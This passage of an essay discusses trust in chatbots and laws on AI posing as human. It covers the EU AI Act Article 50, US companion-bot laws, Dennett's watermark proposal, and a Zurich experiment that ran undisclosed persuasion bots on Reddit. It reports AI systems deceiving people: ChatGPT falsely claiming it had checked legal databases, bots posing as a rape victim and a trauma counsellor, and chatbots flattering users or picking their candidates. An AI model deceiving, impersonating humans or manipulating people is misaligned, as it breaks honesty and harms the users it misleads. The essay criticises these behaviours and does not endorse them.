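Someone behind the machine may still have something to lose. Butlin and Viebahn point out that AI systems can generate "proxy assertions" on behalf of humans. If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, for example, the customer can reasonably treat the mistake as the bank's. This reasoning is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker has probably never considered the user's question. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that speakers commit themselves to the particular person they are talking to. A company may accept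 responsibility for its product in general without making that kind of commitment.

### Judging the source

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes judging AI advisers by their credibility as well as their trustworthiness. A trustworthy adviser is reliable and means well, but AI systems have neither good nor bad intentions. A credible expert only has to know the subject and be truthful. The two can give different advice. A trustworthy doctor, who considers everything that is good for a patient, might play down a small risk to spare them worry, while a credible one would state it. Löschke still wants AI to be trustworthy in the sense of reliable and in line with ethical values, but he thinks advisers need a more specific standard. He turns truthfulness into three design rules: the system shouldn't nudge people toward a choice, tell them what they want to hear, or feign expertise. Dennett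 wanted something like the last rule in 2019, when he imagined requiring makers to list the questions their systems can't responsibly answer.

Users can't easily see whether a chatbot follows such rules, so they have to judge it from the outside. Magnus considers five of the usual ways of doing this and argues that they fail.

One way to decide whether to take a source's word is to rely on its authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have authority, because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of the world. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it couldn't do.

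Readers also use style to judge whether to trust a text. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the two together. Language models learn the style whether or not they get the physics right.

Readers can still reject answers that are implausible in themselves. ChatGPT told Magnus, for example, that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong. But readers can't accept an answer just because it sounds plausible, since the chatbot may not distinguish a guess from a report.

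A more careful reader might test the source on things they already know, a method Magnus calls calibration. This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT's good answer on a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science was no guide to its answer on a related, obscure thesis. Finally, readers can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that anyone who will consult traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

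Magnus was writing in 2023 and 2024, with examples from ChatGPT 3.5, and some of this is now dated. Even then, researchers had found that a model trained only on games of Othello represented the state of the board. Magnus replied that a chatbot learns any such representation mixed up with everything else people say. Chatbots now also search the web and link to what they find, so users can often reach a source that does have authority, though few do. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, describe a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. People who saw an AI-generated summary clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. The point about style is less dated, since chatbots can still give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

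### What a hedge is worth

A good track record could partly substitute for authority. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of how seven chatbots and AI search tools answer voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to a summary of the NPR report, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), errors in 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

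Suppose a voter gets 100 such answers, 86 right and 14 wrong. If they all sound equally sure, tone tells the voter nothing, and each answer is 86% likely to be right. Now suppose that the chatbot hedges, perhaps by adding that a deadline may have changed, on 11 of the 14 wrong answers and 9 of the 86 right ones. (These hedging figures are invented.)

| | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
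| 80 unhedged answers | 77 | 3 | 96% |
| 20 hedged answers | 9 | 11 | 45% |

The chatbot is no more accurate than before, but the voter now has a better idea of which answers to check. Checking the 20 hedged answers with the election office would catch 11 of the 14 errors, while checking 20 answers at random would catch about 3. A disclaimer on all 100 answers wouldn't help the voter choose which ones to check.

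Jaidka and Cai note that standard tests reward chatbots more for guessing confidently than for admitting uncertainty. But models contain some information about how likely they are to be wrong, and researchers have trained them to hedge when their confidence is low and be assertive when it is high. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", reduce overreliance more than generic disclaimers do, but too many of them make the system look incompetent.

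Voters could also choose a better chatbot. In the October data, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. But Magnus warns that we can't judge one chatbot by another's record, and that companies keep changing their systems. Results also depend on the test. In September, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer may be correct as far as it goes. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes significant gaps between answers to questions in English and in Spanish.

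### Deference and one's own judgment

Relying on an AI doesn't by itself reduce a person's epistemic autonomy, which includes deciding when to rely on others. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, nobody can master every subject. The researchers, who work at Google, expect AI systems to become "epistemic agents", which pursue knowledge without constant human input and shape what people know. They set aside whether such systems really have beliefs. To deserve trust, they argue, a system should demonstrate its competence, set out its reasoning so that others can prove it wrong, and be honest, including about the limits of its knowledge.

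Users then have to match their trust to the system. Jaidka and Cai call trust *calibrated* when people's willingness to act on answers without checking them fits how accurate and checkable the answers are. (Magnus uses "calibration" differently, for a way of testing a source.) People can trust too much or too little. One patient spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion, while other people reject accurate answers they could have used. Some users don't bother to check answers even though they could, and others want to but don't know how.

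Whether to defer to a chatbot depends on the kind of question as well as the accuracy of the answer. A voter who asks for a registration deadline wants a fact that an election office can confirm, and loses nothing important by deferring. In NPR's own test of five chatbots, four produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. Choosing a candidate depends partly on what the voter values, so someone who copies such a list lets the chatbot make that judgment too, even if every factual claim behind the list is true.

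Löschke wants people to treat AI advice as one reason among others, never as a replacement for their own reasons, because he thinks only this keeps humans in control. That seems right when a voter is choosing a candidate, but too strict when the voter is looking up a deadline and may have no other reasons to weigh. His rule could even harm patients if they weighed an excellent diagnostic system's results against their own hunches. People can also keep control by deciding which questions to give an AI and when to check its answers.

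Marchal and colleagues worry that a system that solves problems before its user has put them into words could weaken the user's curiosity and judgment. They concede that such effects may take years to show.

A person may also feel more independent than they are. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) treats AI outputs as testimony whose weight depends partly on settings that companies control, such as how much a chatbot remembers and how agreeable it is. In one study the paper cites, longer answers made users more confident without being more accurate. A long conversation can feel like doing one's own research while mostly repeating the user's own views. Morrin and colleagues call such conversations "echo chambers of one". Some people have even developed delusions during them, though this is presumably rare.

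The same back-and-forth can strengthen autonomy if the chatbot makes people think. Marchal and colleagues want AI to support reasoning without replacing it, for instance by asking students what they think of their essay's structure instead of writing the essay. An AI could also help patients judge a doctor's advice by explaining jargon and suggesting questions to ask. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for ballot measures. One mode argues against the user's position, and another asks what would change their mind. Macdonald (2026) reports that Semra Sevi and colleagues ran three experiments in Canada, inviting nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 to use a chatbot that discussed the parties' positions on issues the voters cared about. The researchers found large effects on knowledge.

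Jaidka and Cai describe an experiment in the United States and India in which people who explored political information through chatbots learned more, and felt more confident, than people who got a list of results. But those using a search system based on GPT-4o became worse at recognising misinformation. Making people think before they see the machine's answer seems to help. Asking them to commit to their own answer first reduces overreliance more than explanations do, though people like the system less. Companies may therefore hesitate to build this in, but users can still write down their own answer before asking.

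## Proposals to ban or label AI that poses as human

Governments could respond to counterfeit people in three ways. They could forbid companies to make humanlike AI, allow it but forbid anyone to pass it off as a person, or adopt a *disclosure rule*, a legal duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI or with AI-made content.

A ban on posing as human and a disclosure rule overlap, but a site can break one without breaking the other. If a dating site runs a chatbot called Emily, with a photograph, that never mentions it is a chatbot, the site breaks a disclosure rule but may not break a law that only forbids chatbots to claim to be human. If Emily's profile carries an AI label but the chatbot later tells a customer that it is a real woman, the site may have complied with the disclosure rule and still have broken the ban.

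The legal scholar Frank Pasquale used the metaphor of counterfeiting three years before Dennett. One of the laws he proposed in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that AI "should not counterfeit humanity". At face value, that rules out making humanlike machines as well as lying about them. Another of his laws would require AI systems to always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

In *The Economist* in April 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari proposed a more modest rule, requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. He argued that it is pointless for people to try to change a bot's declared opinions, while the bot can keep refining its messages until it changes theirs.

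Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, which sounds like Pasquale's position. But he also endorsed Harari's demand, and most of his scheme would enforce it. A company could apparently keep selling a very humanlike chatbot as long as everyone could tell it was an AI, since it would no longer be counterfeit.

### Dennett's scheme

Dennett modelled his proposal on banknotes. Many currencies carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles that many colour copiers recognise and refuse to copy. He thought computer scientists could put watermarks, hidden patterns that are similarly hard to defeat, in AI output. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the watermark and interrupts with a warning. Users would need no special skill, which avoids the problem of training people to detect fakes that worried him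 in 2019.

Dennett wanted harsh penalties for anyone who disabled a watermark or passed along content that had lost one. He also wanted AI companies to face *strict liability* for any misuse of their products, which means that nobody would have to prove negligence or bad intent. Executives and technicians would risk life in prison as well as billions in restitution. He expected the companies' insurers to help enforce the rules, because an insurer facing claims of that size would insist that customers be able to recognise an AI.

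Dennett's 2019 proposal already gave insurers this role. He wanted to license the operators of powerful AI systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, and to make them post bonds. Insurers would then press developers to search hard for weaknesses in their products and disclose them. The 2019 plan concerned people who make life-or-death decisions on a machine's advice, while the 2023 plan is aimed mainly at companies whose machines pass for people.

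The prison terms in Dennett's plan are the hardest part to defend. Strict liability is common when a court awards damages, but courts usually reserve long sentences for people who meant harm or were reckless. Under the plan, a careful engineer could go to prison because a stranger found a way to remove the watermark. The civil penalties would probably be enough to make insurers take the risk seriously.

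Dennett also passed over the fact that the circles on banknotes mark genuine money, whereas his watermark would mark the fake. An AI message without a watermark looks just like a message from a person, so the scheme works only if nearly all AI output carries one. Watermarks are also imperfect, because a short text leaves little room for a pattern, rewriting can weaken it, and a detector will sometimes flag human writing.

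### The law so far

No legislature has adopted anything like this scheme, but several have passed laws against some forms of *AI impersonation*, in which an AI system passes as a real or invented person.

| Law | In force | Whom it binds | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2018) | Since July 2019 | People who use bots to sell things or sway votes | Yes |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Since August 2026 | AI companies and professional users | Yes |
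| Companion-chatbot laws in twelve US states | Three now, nine in 2027 | Chatbot providers | Not always |
| New York's S9051 | From January 2027 | Chatbot providers whose users may be minors | No |

California's law is the narrowest. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that poses as a human only to make conversation is therefore legal. A bot that sells products under a human name is apparently legal too, if it describes them accurately. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law exempts online platforms and counts an account as a bot only if a person is behind almost none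 of its posts. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), stalled in committee.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Companies must also mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Professional users must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

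These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. However, systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, a much lighter penalty than life in prison.

In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) applied the disclosure rule to bots on social media and to AI agents that book, buy or negotiate for people. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, which is close to what Pasquale wanted. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

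The non-binding guidelines also clarify which cases the rules don't cover. Someone who posts deepfakes on social media for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label them. Platforms that only spread other people's AI content have no labelling duty under the Act. A company that releases a model without building a complete system around it falls outside Article 50. An AI doesn't have to be disclosed when a person properly reviews its reply and sends it themselves. Dennett's rule against passing along counterfeits would presumably cover at least some of these cases.

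The EU has gone beyond labels in one narrow area. On 2 December it banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, even if the images are labelled. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, some once and others repeatedly. Several forbid chatbots from claiming to be human when the user is a minor. Washington's law forbids this for all users, so it comes closest of the twelve to a general ban on AI posing as human. But most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over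 time, and all except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes. The laws therefore do little to stop a political operator from using AI to pose as a thousand voters, which is closer to what Dennett feared.

New York went further in late October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists a dozen features that companies may not offer to minors. One is any output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, is alive or has human emotions. Others include claiming a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, and using personal details the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. Companies must also withhold these features from anyone whose age they haven't checked, as Gioino (2026) explains in *New York just banned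 AI chatbots from pretending to be human*. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Customer-service bots and some other tools are exempt if they can't discuss unrelated topics.

For minors, this is stricter than Dennett's scheme. A chatbot that plays Sherlock Holmes under a large AI label would apparently still break the law. But once an adult has passed an age check, S9051 allows a chatbot to tell them that it is human. The list, which includes flattery, is also vague in places. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

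### Secret bots on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed bots on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The team's summary of its results, *Can AI Change Your View?*, is unpublished.

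The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third used a model with extra training on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, used an AI judge to pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

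The personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human comments won one about 3% of the time. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), no user ever said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

These figures allow only a loose comparison with humans. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that users later deleted, which left 478. They also skipped posts that required recent knowledge. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure comes from ordinary users. A delta is a public concession, not necessarily a lasting change of belief. Most importantly for disclosure rules, no comments carried an AI label, so the experiment can't show how much of the success depended on concealment.

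The experiment was unethical. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers neither asked the moderators beforehand nor got users' consent. *META*, a post to the forum's users by the CMV Mod Team (2025), lists some of the identities the bots assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had read every comment before it was posted, supposedly to keep out anything harmful. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission. The university formally warned the lead researcher and later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

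The laws above probably wouldn't have stopped this. The bots weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election, so California's law wouldn't apply. The EU's Act exempts AI systems that exist only for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell a machine from a human. The forum's rule was stricter than these laws, but the moderators had no way to know that anyone was breaking it.

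### Do labels make AI less persuasive?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) describe roughly the experiment that the Zurich study left out. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

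The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so most of them had noticed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of a little under 2 points. A label could still reduce the persuasive effect slightly, but probably by less than a fifth.

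The human label is closer to Dennett's worry because it attributed an AI's words to a person. Participants who saw it moved about one point more than those who saw the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among participants who believed their label, the gap was 1.8 points and narrowly missed statistical significance, so posing as human could still give a small advantage.

Results have differed in other experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, and another in which disclosure hardly mattered if the message suited the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues also chose conditions in which a label might matter little. They labelled the AI an "expert", chose policies few people felt strongly about, and used messages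 that relied on evidence, which a reader can weigh without knowing who collected it.

Posing as human should matter more when the speaker's humanity is part of the evidence. A bot's story about surviving abuse is worthless once readers know that it didn't happen to anyone. A thousand accounts supporting a policy are evidence of public opinion only if there are people behind them. Gallegos and colleagues tested neither kind of message. A disclosure rule could therefore help against fake testimony and fake public support, even if it hardly changes how persuasive a well-argued paragraph is.

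### Who would escape, and who would pay

People who set out to deceive can work from abroad or run an open model, which anyone can download and alter. Dennett expected this, but thought limited success would still be well worth having. Police have never eliminated counterfeit money, yet most people don't examine every banknote they receive. The comparison is slightly too favorable to his scheme, since software costs almost nothing to copy, while a forger has to print and pass each note. Also, if every chatbot that follows the law is labeled, people may trust an unlabeled one more. Still, a rule that only the big companies obeyed would stop their products from deceiving an enormous number of users.

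Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, objected in August 2026 that watermarks burden honest users. Someone who has an AI draft a letter in a language they barely speak has deceived nobody, yet software could flag the letter, while a propagandist would remove the mark. The EU partly allows for this by exempting AI that only helps with standard editing. That month, as Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, people also disputed whether watermarks make the writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected the claim that they do.

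Schliesser worries that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact, perhaps by building a surveillance society to stop people from treating the wrong things as persons. He mentions the film *Blade Runner*, in which police test suspects to find out whether they are human. He still wants regulation, but he wants lawmakers to take expert advice early and to weigh the danger of government overreaction against the more immediate danger from AI companies.

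In *Regulating Bot Speech*, the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo describe how laws like California's, which require only bots to identify themselves, can also affect humans. If someone accuses an account of being a bot, its owner may have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise, and so lose the anonymity that American courts protect as part of free speech. Some bots are also works of art that may succeed only while the audience is unsure what they are.

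The risk to free speech depends largely on who must comply. Article 50 places its main disclosure duty on companies, and a regulator can test a company's chatbot without identifying any of its users. Article 50 also lets artists disclose deepfakes without spoiling the work. Dennett's proposal for warnings on every device is riskier, because each false alarm would label a real person as fake to an audience.

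Danaher and Sommers both objected that the harms Dennett feared don't require humanlike AI. Recommender algorithms steer attention without posing as people, and openly artificial chatbots have changed people's minds about conspiracy theories and elections. This is good reason to doubt that a ban alone would protect democracy. But the objection doesn't address the Reddit moderators' complaint that people don't come to their forum to discuss their views with AI. Those users lost the chance to decide whom they were talking to, whether or not the bots persuaded them.

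### Proving that one is human

The reverse approach is to label people instead of AI. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which let someone prove online that they are human without revealing their identity. An issuer, perhaps a government, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person's phone stores the credential. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show only that it holds a valid credential. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

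This is closer to how money works, because genuine notes carry a mark that counterfeiters have to forge. It also works against people abroad and people with open models, who can ignore a labelling law but can't easily obtain ten thousand credentials.

The privacy risks arise mostly when a credential is issued, because the issuer needs something hard to fake, such as a passport or a body scan. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data. People without documents, or with good reason to avoid their government, could be shut out of any site that demands a credential. If only a few issuers exist, they decide who counts as a person online. Users also have to trust that the cryptography is sound and that no government will later force the issuer to weaken it.

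S9051 requires chatbot companies to offer at least one age check that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The European Commission suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets to identify AI agents as well as people.

A credential shows that a person is behind an account, but not that the person wrote the posts. Someone could prove they are human once and then let a chatbot write their posts for years, or rent the credential to a company. But if each person can have only one credential, the company would need to recruit a thousand people to fake a crowd of a thousand.
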